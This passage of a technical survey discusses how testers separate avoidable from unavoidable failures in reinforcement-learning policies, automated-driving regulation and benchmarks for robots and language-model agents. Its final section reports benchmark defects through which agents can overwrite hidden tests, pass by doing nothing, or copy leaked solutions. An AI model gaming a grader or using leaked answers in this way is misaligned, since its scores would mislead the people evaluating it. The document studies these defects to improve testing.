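Locating the bad decision also matters when control passes between two policies. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a pole-balancing system in which a safety policy takes over from a goal-seeking one when the situation looks dangerous. With one setting of the switching thresholds, all the failures happened while the safety policy was in control. The paper attributes them to switching too late, but also suggests that the safety policy had too little training on the states in which it took over.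 Checking whether the pole could still be saved at the moment of the switch would distinguish the two explanations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) tries to learn the boundary around dead ends in advance and trains a separate recovery policy to maximise safety.

### Searching backwards from the failure

Jain and colleagues define a bad decision, or fault, for tasks in which actions can have several outcomes. As before, a state is safe if some policy is certain to avoid the unsafe condition from there. A fault consists of a safe state and the action the policy takes there, where at least one possible outcome of that action is an unsafe state. In the truck example, the only fault is speeding up in s₁.

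A single run can contain several faults, because a decision can be a fault even if it did not lead to the unsafe outcome that occurred. For example, a driver may pull out twice without looking and crash only the second time. Both decisions are faults if the driver could have stayed safe by waiting.

To confirm a bug, the tester only has to find one safe policy, but confirming a fault also requires proving that some outcome leaves no safe policy, which is usually harder. Jain and colleagues start at the end of a failed run and work backwards, using their TarjanSafe search to decide whether a safe policy exists from each state. The search stores its verdicts on later states so it can reuse them when it reaches earlier ones. It also recognises loops. A policy that circles forever without meeting the unsafe condition is safe, but the search accepts a loop only after checking every outcome that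 could lead out of it.

They tested this on block stacking, sliding puzzles, trucks on a line and control problems such as following another car. Most of the policies were small networks trained by reinforcement learning, and each had at least one unsafe run. To find these runs, they followed the policy from an initial state and chose the random outcomes that seemed to bring it closest to failure. In Blocksworld, this search found no unsafe runs in 1,000 attempts.

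TarjanSafe located at least one fault in 86 per cent of the failed runs, but rarely more than one. A run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure must contain a fault, so each of the remaining runs either started in an unsafe state or was too hard for the search.

The limited search, which allows only one or two departures from the tested policy, can also help plan a repair. If a single departure is enough, changing one decision would prevent the failure. But a policy limited to one departure cannot rely on a loop that needs a departure on every pass, so the limited search misses some safe alternatives. It can also place the fault too early, at the last state from which one change would have been enough. It was faster than the full search on some runs and slower on others.

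Schmalz and Jain later matched TarjanSafe's speed on these tasks with their own algorithm. On safe states in a version of the game Flappy Bird, where a bird has to dodge obstacles indefinitely, its running time grew exponentially more slowly than TarjanSafe's. The algorithm decided almost all states within a second in tasks with up to 80 integer variables.

These searches are so fast partly because the safe alternative doesn't have to achieve anything. For example, a truck can stay safe by never moving. If delivering a parcel requires an action that could end badly with enough bad luck, then every policy that attempts the delivery is faulty under this definition.

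The definition also ignores how likely the bad outcome is. A tester who knows P*, the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from each state, can instead measure how much an action a raises it:

Σ T(s, a)(s′) · P*(s′) − P*(s)

In the earlier driving example, braking led to a crash in 5 per cent of runs and changing lanes in 30 per cent. Changing lanes therefore adds 25 percentage points to the risk of a crash, and braking adds none. If the car brakes and skids, the probability of a crash rises from 5 to 50 per cent because of bad luck, not a bad decision. Under the worst-case definition, this example contains no fault, because its first state already counts as unsafe.

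Jain and colleagues do not use faults to improve a policy, leaving that to future work. Retraining experiments so far have used whole bug states or examples of successful behaviour.

### Practising on confirmed bugs

A developer can retrain a policy starting from a bug state without knowing which later action was wrong. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, chose starting states for training to make a policy safer. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, started training from bug states identified by the test oracle that compares a state with an easier one.

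Before training, their program generates 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each a state and an easier version of it. It then tests the policy 50 times during training. In each test, it runs the policy several times from both states of every pair and flags the easier state only if the policy earned less there in every comparison. If the policy did equally well from both states, it would earn less from the easier one in ten out of ten comparisons only about once in a thousand times.

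The flagged states go into a collection from which some of the later practice runs start. A state flagged in several tests enters the collection several times, so the policy practises on it more often. The probability of starting from the collection is

p* = α(1 − Δ)

where Δ is the average change in reward from one run to the next, as a fraction of the highest reward. The researchers set α to 0.5 in five games and 0.35 in the sixth. If rewards change by 20 per cent on average, 40 per cent of the practice runs start from a bug when α is 0.5. When training becomes unstable, Δ rises and the policy spends more time on ordinary starting states.

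Eniser and colleagues ran the same learning algorithm five times with the extra starting states and five times without them, as a baseline. They compared the numbers of bugs in policies with similar rewards.

| Game | Bugs compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | fewer at every reward level |
| Highway (not the earlier game of that name) | substantially fewer overall |
| Dynamic Obstacle | slightly fewer at every reward level |
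| Go To Object | fewer at the two highest levels, mixed below |
| Intersection | fewer at some levels, more at one |
| BipedalWalker | fewer at middling levels, otherwise similar |

Training on bugs made high-reward policies slightly less common, though it still produced some in every game. The researchers suspect that in difficult games such as BipedalWalker, this training makes a policy worse at handling the usual starting states.

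These results are encouraging, but the tests counted bugs in the same pool that supplied the extra starting states, so the policy may have learned to handle those states without making fewer mistakes elsewhere. Testing also takes a lot of simulation, since 50 tests with 1,000 pairs and ten runs from each state would need a million runs. The comparison does not show what ordinary training could have achieved with that extra simulation.

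### Choosing among trained policies

The last policy that training produces is not always the best. In *On Picking Good Policies*, Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) used test results to choose among policies saved during training. For each kind of planning task, they trained ASNets from four random starting points for 60 epochs (rounds of training) each and kept the policy from every epoch, which gave 240 candidates. The training tasks were small because a planner had to supply good actions for the network to imitate. To choose a policy, the researchers added 40 larger validation tasks.

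Their test score gives equal weight to the number of validation tasks solved, the share of additional test states solved and the share of those states flagged as bugs. The table adds up the results, averaged over four repetitions, for ten kinds of task.

| Selection rule | Test tasks solved, out of 594 |
|---|---|
| stop after solving all training tasks in 20 consecutive epochs, otherwise take the last policy | 267.9 |
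| lowest error on the training data | 284.3 |
| most validation tasks solved | 432.1 |
| best test score | 433.5 |
| most test tasks solved (impossible in practice) | 461.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from using larger validation tasks. Looking for bugs as well hardly changed the total, though it helped in Transport (41.0 tasks instead of 38.8) and hurt in Spanner (73.0 instead of 81.8).

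The bug tests had a larger effect on the quality of the plans. On tasks that all the compared policies could solve from the initial state, the share of test states flagged as bugs fell from 66.7 to 47.5 per cent in Miconic, where lifts carry passengers, and from 30.3 to 21.4 per cent in Transport. Most of these bugs were detours, so the experiment provides little evidence about avoidable failures. In preliminary trials, choosing a policy by its bugs alone worked less well than using the combined score, possibly because an oracle may confirm few bugs in a policy that fails almost everywhere.

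Eisenhut and colleagues also used the score during training to choose which earlier policy to train further. With a budget of 40 epochs, the resulting policies solved 387.3 test tasks in total, compared with 357.5 when the program picked earlier policies at random. With 240 epochs, the policies trained with random choice solved more tasks, 443.3 compared with 426.7. A high score early in training can apparently lead the program to pass over policies that would have become better later. The researchers did not examine whether it would have been better to use the testing time for more training tasks.

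### Repair with demonstrations and rules

Another way to repair a policy is to retrain it on examples of successful behaviour. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) first search for one successful run of the task, backing up whenever the search reaches an unsafe state. They start tests near the points where the search backed up, because these mark dangerous situations. A second search varies the successful run to produce many others. If the policy fails a test, they collect successful behaviour from nearby states and retrain the policy on it, together with new experience.

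This repair removed most of the unsafe behaviour that the tests had found in a level of Super Mario Bros. and in grid mazes, while longer training without repair did not make the policies safer. The method does not separately check whether failures were avoidable, but most of them probably were, because the tests start close to a run that succeeded. The program can also only repair failures for which it has successful examples nearby, which helps exclude unavoidable ones.

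Rules can change a policy's behaviour without retraining the network. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* extracts rules from a policy's decisions and extends them by symmetry. If a Pac-Man policy has learned not to walk into a wall to the north, the method adds the same rule for the other three directions. It then enforces the rules while the policy runs and keeps those that raise the average reward. A higher reward shows that the original policy was not optimal, and the rule describes the kind of situation that policy handled badly.

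In the full-sized Pac-Man level, rules raised the average reward from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, while doubling the training time left it at 1,552.4. In one highway simulation, the reward rose from 48.1 to 193.8 with rules and to 74.3 with more training. At an intersection, rules raised it only from 11.5 to 12.7. The individual rules are less convincing evidence of weaknesses. In the basic highway task, only 5 per cent of the rule sets passed a significance test at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance alone could produce. Randomly generated rules passed more often than the symmetry-based ones in three of the five driving tasks.

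*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) takes the corrections from other policies. Its program searches for network conditions in which a learned controller has high regret relative to the best of several hand-written controllers. In one case, the learned controller Sage achieved 94 per cent less throughput than BBR, an established method, because Sage slowed down too sharply after occasional data losses. Further training on difficult conditions only partly fixed this and made Sage perform worse under normal conditions.

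Rules based on what the better controller had done differently reduced the performance gaps of three learned controllers by 79 to 85 per cent, while normal performance stayed the same or improved slightly. The rules take effect only when a risky state is detected, whereas retraining changes weights that the network also uses in ordinary situations.

### Whether filtering improves retraining

None of these studies shows that filtering out unavoidable failures improves retraining. To isolate the effect, a developer would have to retrain one copy of a policy on confirmed bugs and another on all failed test states, give both the same amount of practice, and compare them on new states. Eniser and colleagues compared bug-only practice with ordinary training. Eisenhut and colleagues' test score counts every unsolved state against a policy, whether or not it was solvable. The repair and rule experiments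 have no version that uses unfiltered failures.

The closest evidence comes from Rutherford and colleagues, who found that choosing practice levels by failure rate worked well only once they had removed the unsolvable ones. That supports filtering, but they were training policies from scratch on generated levels, not repairing a finished policy.

The benefit of filtering probably depends on how many failures are unavoidable. Blocksworld has none, so a filter has no useless practice states to remove. In LunarLander, many of the crashes started from states where they were already unavoidable, so practising from those states could not have taught the policy to prevent them. Practice also can't help if it starts too late in an avoidable failure. In the truck example, the policy can learn to stop in time by practising from s₁, but not from s₃.

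A filter can also remove too much. In Floortile, keeping only the bugs that the Lookahead oracle confirmed would have discarded about 85 per cent of the useful starting states along with the hopeless ones.

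## Avoidable and unavoidable collisions in automated driving

Regulators who approve automated cars also have to separate the crashes a car should have prevented from the rest. They cannot compute what the best possible policy would do in real traffic, so they compare the car with an agreed standard of driving. Relying on crash statistics alone would take too long. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano et al., 2022) cites an estimate that 100 cars would have to drive day and night for about 225 years to show that they are safer than human drivers, and a change to the software could mean starting again.

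### The reference driver in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at up to 130 km/h, without input from the driver. Such a system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex uses simulation to determine which collisions are preventable. The simulation places a model, meant to represent a competent and careful human driver, in a dangerous situation, such as another car cutting in. If the modelled driver avoids the collision, it counts as preventable and the system must avoid it too.

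The modelled driver is a comparison policy. If it avoids a collision, any car with equally good brakes could have avoided it too. If it collides, a better driver might still have avoided the collision, so the oracles described earlier would give no verdict. The regulation instead classes the collision as unpreventable, although the annex notes that an automated system might be able to prevent some of these collisions.

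The annex offers two models as guidance. Both can brake but not swerve. In the careful-driver model, other cars may wander up to 0.375 m to either side of the centre of their lane. When a car moves further than that, the driver needs 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.59 m/s². The driver brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 seconds.

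The main text of the regulation has a separate rule for the system itself. It must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in at constant speed if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed. The tester checks this when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m over the lane marking, and the sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. The formula gives the system 0.35 seconds to react and assumes that it then brakes at 6 m/s².

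These values come from the version that entered into force in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists later supplements, including proposals on data storage and transitional provisions.

### A cut-in with numbers

Suppose the tested car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A car 24 m ahead in the next lane travels at 15 m/s and starts to move across at a constant 1 m/s. The lanes are 3.5 m wide and each car is 1.9 m wide, so their sides are 1.6 m apart. If the tested car does not brake, the gap closes by 10 m every second:

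| Time | Position of the other car | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | starts to move across | 24.0 m |
| 0.375 s | leaves its wandering zone | 20.25 m |
| 0.8 s | reaches the lane marking | 16.0 m |
| 1.1 s | is 0.3 m over the marking | 13.0 m |

The careful driver starts braking 1.15 seconds after the other car leaves its zone, when the gap has shrunk to 8.75 m. Slowing to the other car's speed takes 9.47 m, including 5.54 m while the braking builds up. The cars therefore collide at a closing speed of about 3.3 m/s, and the model classes the collision as unpreventable. To avoid it, the driver would have needed a starting gap of at least 24.7 m.

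The rule for the system leads to the opposite verdict. At 1.1 seconds, the time to collision is 1.3 seconds, which is more than the threshold of 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, so the system must avoid this collision. It can do so because it has 9.5 m left after its reaction time and needs only 8.3 m. Since the rule is a requirement and the models are only guidance, the verdict should follow the rule.

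### Drivers who anticipate

The annex's other model, the fuzzy safety model, comes from Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Fuzzy logic allows a condition such as "unsafe" to be partly true. The model checks whether the two cars' paths are likely to cross. If they are, it calculates two danger values between 0 and 1. The first rises when the gap would be too short if the other car braked hard, and leads to gentle braking of up to 4 m/s². The second rises when a collision is imminent, and increases the braking to as much as 6 m/s². The reaction time is 0.75 seconds.

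In the example, this model detects the danger as soon as the other car starts to move across. It begins to brake at 0.75 seconds, when the gap is 16.5 m. Even braking at 4 m/s², it needs about 14.1 m, so the collision is preventable.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driving-technology company Mobileye developed, is a set of rules for deciding who is to blame for a crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) presents the rules as a mathematical version of a driver's duty of care. The rules are based on "reasonable" assumptions about how badly others might behave, because a driver who allowed for the worst that everyone else might do could not drive at all.

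Mattas and colleagues turned these rules into a simulated driver that brakes hard when the distances ahead and to the side are both too short. The safe distance ahead is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

where v is the speed of the car behind, w the speed of the car in front and ρ the reaction time. The car behind may accelerate at a during its reaction time and then brakes at b, while the car in front brakes at c. With the researchers' values (ρ = 0.75 s, a = 3 m/s², b = c = 6 m/s²), the safe distance in the example is 62.7 m. The actual gap of 24 m is acceptable while both cars keep to their lanes, because the rules then require only about 1.4 m between their sides. Once the other car moves across at 1 m/s, they require about 3.4 m, and the RSS driver brakes 0.75 seconds later.

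The standards therefore differ in how large the starting gap must be before this collision counts as preventable:

| Standard | Smallest starting gap |
|---|---|
| careful-driver model | 24.7 m |
| rule for the system | 22.8 m |
| fuzzy safety model | about 18 m |
| RSS driver | about 17 m |
| full braking the instant the other car moves | 6.6 m |

These distances are calculations from the published parameters, not results from the regulation or from Mattas and colleagues.

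RSS also treats blame separately from avoidability. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses the RSS rules to decide who is responsible for simulated collisions. A car that followed every rule is not responsible, even if it could have avoided the crash. Regulation 157 goes further and requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

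### Checking the models against real drivers

Mattas and colleagues tested the models on drone recordings of German motorways. They selected 99 severe cut-ins. The human drivers had avoided a collision in all of them, so any collision by a model meant that it had wrongly classified a preventable situation as unpreventable. They also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of cars in adjacent lanes in which neither car crossed the lane marking, so there was no cut-in to brake for.

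| Model | Collisions in 99 survived cut-ins | Braked without a cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| rule for the system, simulated as a driver | 14 | 0 |
| careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS driver | 0 | 786 |
| fuzzy safety model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins where the first two models collided, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². Many drivers see a lane change coming and slow down early, which these two models cannot do. In the pairs without a cut-in, the fuzzy model braked in 6.5 per cent of them, usually gently, while the RSS driver braked in 0.3 per cent of them, but hard.

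The zeros in the middle column are weaker evidence than they seem because the recordings contain no crashes, so a model that called every collision preventable would also score zero. The careful-driver model may also do better now, because the tested version waited until the other car had moved another 0.72 m, whereas the current text gives the driver 0.4 seconds. If the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s, the tested version's wait is 0.32 seconds longer.

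In simulated cut-ins, the RSS driver sometimes caused the collision by braking. If the tested car had kept its speed, it would have passed before the other car reached its lane. The fuzzy model checks for this case and does not brake. The models agreed much more when a car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary obstacle. None of them could respond to the obstacle before it was visible, so whether the collision was judged avoidable depended mainly on reaction time and braking strength.

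Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, used more dangerous events, 38 near-crashes from a study of American drivers. They removed each driver's evasive braking from the recording and simulated the models' responses instead. Without any reaction, 24 of the events would have ended in a crash. The careful-driver model crashed in three of these. Its reaction time is fixed, however urgent the situation, and it typically braked half a second later than the real driver. All three crashes involved a car that moved across quickly.

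The fuzzy model avoided every crash but typically braked 0.7 seconds before the real driver. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. The comparison favours the human drivers because a near-crash is by definition an event in which the driver avoided a crash. But the drivers were not chosen for their skill, and two thirds were under 35, so a model of a competent and careful driver should also avoid crashing in these events.

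Some researchers use probabilities or a range of driver models instead of a single model that classifies each collision as avoidable or unavoidable. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses simulations to estimate the probability that a skilled, attentive driver cannot avoid a collision. The European project i4Driving is building a library of human driver models as a safety baseline, according to CORDIS's *A model library of driving behaviours*.

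### Inevitable collision states

Robotics has a stricter standard that does not involve a human driver. In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama define such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. This corresponds to a state from which no policy can avoid failure. *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook section, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall, when its momentum already makes a crash certain.

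The set of states in which a collision is unavoidable grows quickly with speed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 0.6 m to stop from 10 km/h, 16 m from 50 km/h and 64 m from 100 km/h. To judge whether the car could have avoided hitting a wall, the tester needs to know only the car's physical limits, but in moving traffic the tester also has to assume what other road users will do.

In the cut-in example, suppose the other car is certain to keep its speed and sideways movement. The tested car needs a gap of at least 6.6 m to avoid a collision by braking fully at once. If both cars are 4.5 m long and the gap is below 7 m, it can instead hold its speed and pass the other car before their sides meet. The collision is therefore avoidable at any starting gap.

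Now suppose the other car brakes at 7.59 m/s² as it moves across. It stops after 14.8 m, so the tested car has 24 + 14.8 = 38.8 m to stop. Even if the tested car immediately brakes just as hard, it needs 41.2 m. Unless it can steer away, the same starting state is now an inevitable collision state.

If the tester assumes that other drivers might do anything, a collision counts as inevitable from nearly every state on a busy road, since a car in the next lane could always swerve at the last moment. In *Motion Safety with People*, Fraichard (2015) questions the idea of absolute safety for robots that share space with people. A weaker guarantee is that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens, but this suits a robot in a corridor better than a car on a motorway.

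### Generating collisions that another planner avoids

A tester can also show that a collision was avoidable by changing the car's software. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Calò, Arcaini and Ali looked for simulated collisions that the same driving system would have avoided with a different configuration. The reconfigured system is a comparison policy, and its collision-free run shows that the original crash was avoidable.

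One way to find avoidable collisions is to search first for a collision and then for a configuration that avoids it (the sequential approach). Another is to search for both at once (the combined approach). In a comparison, the combined approach found more avoidable collisions, including some where the sequential approach found none. A search for collisions alone can end with ones so severe that no available configuration avoids them.

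As with other policy comparisons, the method cannot determine whether a collision was avoidable if every configuration crashes, and a configuration that avoids one collision may drive worse in other situations.

*Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghodsi, Hari et al., 2021) generates a set of possible paths through a scenario and identifies which safe ones remain at different times. The point of no return, at least among the generated paths, is the moment when no safe one remains. *A²CoST* (Wang, Xu et al., 2023) generates avoidable collisions that involve several adversarial vehicles. It uses answer set programming, in which a solver searches for situations that satisfy a list of logical rules.

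Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* that many studies generate collisions without a principled way to tell whether they were avoidable. Their benchmarks, intended for both testing and verification, formally define the conditions under which a collision is avoidable.

### Which standard to use

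Under a lenient human standard, a crash that a better system would avoid can count as unavoidable. In the example with a 24 m gap, the collision counts as unavoidable under the careful-driver model but preventable under the other four standards. Olleja and colleagues warn that a system approved against such a model could be dangerous in traffic.

A standard can also be too strict. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly within its lane and, a second or two later, suddenly cuts in. The fuzzy model may brake for the harmless drift and so avoid the collision by luck. To pass the test, the system would then have to do better than a competent and careful human could.

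Requiring full braking the instant the other car moves sideways is stricter still. At that moment, the system cannot distinguish a lane change from wandering. A policy that braked fully for every small sideways movement would endanger the traffic behind it. This is the problem of hindsight again, because the best response is clear only after the lane change.

A fairer standard for finding software faults would compare the tested car with an alternative policy that has the same sensors, reaction time and brakes, and no knowledge of the future. The regulation's rule for the system comes close, since it uses a machine's reaction time instead of a human's. But the rule allows for no reaction until the other car is over the marking, and it leaves out both steering and early, gentle braking.

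A test can also apply any of these standards too late in the scenario. In the example, both the fuzzy model and the RSS driver collide when the starting gap is 10 m. If the tested car had been passing the slower traffic at 20 m/s instead of 25 m/s, the RSS driver would have needed a gap of only 6.8 m to avoid the collision. The collision may therefore be unpreventable once the other car moves, but avoidable a few seconds earlier, when the tested car chose its speed.

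## Unsolvable tasks in tests of robots and language-model agents

In a planning task or a collision test, a program can check the outcome exactly. Newer robots and software agents receive their tasks in ordinary language, so someone first has to write a program that checks whether an instruction such as "pick the apple" or "fix this bug" was carried out. If that program is wrong, it may report a failure when the robot or agent succeeded.

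### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. Testers usually judge it by the final state of a simulated scene. In one standard task, the robot succeeds if it lifts the named object by at least 2 cm for five consecutive frames. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* adds a check that compares the path of the robot's hand before and after one change to the test. The last column below is not from the study, but it matters for whether a failure was avoidable.

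| Change | Expected effect on the path | Would the original motions still succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| synonym in the instruction ("grab" for "pick") | none | yes |
| slightly different lighting | none | yes |
| extra object 10 cm from the target | none | yes, if it is out of the way |
| target object in a new place | a shift of similar size | no |
| negated instruction ("don't pick the apple") | a different path or no movement | no, but staying still would |

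The study covered five models, two simulated robots and four tasks. The researchers started from 1,864 successful runs and applied each change to all of them, which gave 9,320 pairs. They tried three tolerances for the distance between the two paths. For instance, under one tolerance, a synonym violates the relation if the path shifts by more than 20 cm.

| Tolerance | Task failure only | Task failure and violation | Violation only |
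|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 640 | 3,655 | 3,527 |
| 20 cm | 1,776 | 2,519 | 1,991 |
| 30 cm | 2,877 | 1,418 | 882 |

The robots failed the task in 4,295 of the changed runs, or 46 per cent, a count that does not depend on the tolerance. The number of violations largely reflects the choice of tolerance, because the researchers set the three values near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. Chance could also explain much of the overlap between violations and task failures. At 20 cm, 48 per cent of the pairs violate a relation, and 2,519 pairs show both a violation and a task failure, compared with about 2,080 expected if the two were unrelated.

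A violated relation need not be an avoidable failure, because the robot may take a different path to the apple and still pick it up. Conversely, a hand that stops a centimetre short of the apple stays well within the tolerance but fails the task. The violations do reveal collisions and unsteady movements, but these count as failures only if the tester has defined them as failures.

Adding an object is the only one of the five changes that clearly gives an easier task and a harder one to compare, and the study tests it in the less useful direction, from the easier scene to the harder one. As with the highway, a failure after such a change does not by itself prove that the policy made a bad decision.

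Some changes, though, such as a synonym or different lighting, leave the physical scene as it was, so the motions from the original run should still complete the task. If the simulator is repeatable, replaying them would prove that a task failure was avoidable. Replaying would also show whether an extra object was out of the way. It would not help with a target that has moved, which might now be out of reach. The pooled totals do not show how many of the 4,295 task failures followed each change, so the avoidable share is unknown.

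A check of the final state also cannot distinguish a robot that never reaches the object from one that drops it at the last moment. *MANGO* (2026) therefore generates finer checks automatically from the instruction. These can help locate where a run went wrong, but they do not show whether another policy would have done better.

### Three causes of a failed task

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser. A benchmark for such agents is a collection of tasks, each with an instruction, an environment of files and software, and a grader. A reported failure can mean that the agent decided badly, that no agent could have done the task, or that the grader rejected correct work. In the last case the test oracle is wrong, and searching for a better run is pointless because the agent's run was already good enough.

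SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects, has supplied many examples. The agent sees a description of a fault and the code from before the project's developers repaired it. It passes if its changes satisfy a set of hidden tests, some of which come from the developers' repair.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them.

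In 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so an agent fails if it solves the problem with a differently named function. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one repair fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

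The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems, which were ones that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. Selecting failed cases also selects the unsolvable ones, as happens with test generators that search for failures. As agents improve, unsolvable problems make up a larger share of their failures. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score 83.6 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

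OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents supervised by humans judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4 per cent of all public tasks), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken task the filter did not flag.

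A broken task is not always unsolvable. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the public tasks, so if 30 per cent are broken, at least 10 points of that score come from broken tasks. Some of these are too easy to pass. For 9.4 per cent of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would accept incomplete work. Subtracting these from the engineers' own total of 34.1 per cent leaves about 25 per cent. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post with an independent audit of the whole set, puts the unsolvable share at 15 to 24 per cent, the upper end of which is close to this figure.

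### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two requirements that these audits mix together. Outcome validity means that the grade correctly shows whether the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Impossible tasks and shortcuts both violate task validity. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper assessed, seven fell short on outcome validity and seven on task validity.

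| Benchmark | Defect | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | doing nothing passes every deliberately impossible task | an agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, programming | agents can overwrite the hidden tests | 100% is possible without solving any task |
| KernelBench, programs for graphics chips | the tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | correctness overstated by 31 points |
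| OSWorld, tasks in a web browser | websites have changed since the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | one agent's score understated by 28 points |

Only the OSWorld defect makes agents look worse than they are. The other three hide bad decisions, which matters just as much to a tester looking for bugs.

τ-bench deliberately includes impossible tasks. A customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the rules and refuse. An unsolvable request can therefore be a good test if the grader can recognise the right response. On these tasks, τ-bench's grader checked only that the booking records were unchanged, so an agent that returned empty messages passed all of them. That agent scored 38 per cent overall, more than the 35 per cent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

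Graders are programs, so they can be tested. *Veritas* (2026) runs the official graders of several benchmarks on answers whose correct grade is known or should not change, which is metamorphic testing applied to the oracle. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks to the reference solution after one block of its changes was removed. MCP-Atlas uses a language model as the judge for 500 tasks. The judge changed its verdict on 72 of them when rerun on identical input, and rejected a correct paraphrase on 47.

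### Solvability by witness

Testers usually show that a task is solvable by relying on a witness, somebody or something that has solved it. The most common witness is a reference solution. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues recommend one that runs automatically, and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, includes one for each task.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used reference solutions in an audit of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Reviewers had checked the tasks thoroughly before release, but 28 needed repair. In 12 of those, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. Rerunning a task's reference solution exposes this kind of defect because the solution no longer works.

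A reference solution is much less useful for detecting a grader that is too strict, because it passes the grader by construction. In five of the tasks, agents passed at most 15 per cent of the time before the repair and more than half the time after it, mainly because the old graders had rejected valid solutions. The reference solution had also passed both versions of the SWE-bench kind of test, because the developers' own fix contains `get_annotation`, which the tests import. This shows only that an agent can pass if it already knows that name. As in the example of the fallen tree beyond the hill, the agent cannot see information it needs, which here is in the tests.

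Time limits raise a similar difficulty. Buchanan and colleagues require each task's time and memory limits to be at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader need, which prevents a correct solution from failing because a computer was slightly slow. But a solution that runs in seconds may take an hour to find, so the rule does not show that any agent could find it in the time allowed.

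Over half of the failed attempts on the repaired benchmark ended in a timeout. Buchanan and colleagues also gave agents up to 32 times the normal time limit. Under the normal limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2 (both are programs that connect a model to its tools), but most of this gap disappeared with the longer limit. If the model completes a task within the normal limit using Codex but times out using Terminus-2, a developer who can replace the connecting program could have avoided the timeout. The Codex run is weaker evidence that a developer who can change only the model could have avoided it.

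Another agent's success can also show that a task is solvable, as in policy comparison, but here that agent may have had an unfair advantage. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro from the projects' records of past changes. Neither kind of success shows that an agent without the leaked answer could have passed.

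If a strict grader rejects one agent's correct work and accepts another's, comparing the two agents can produce a false bug report about the first.

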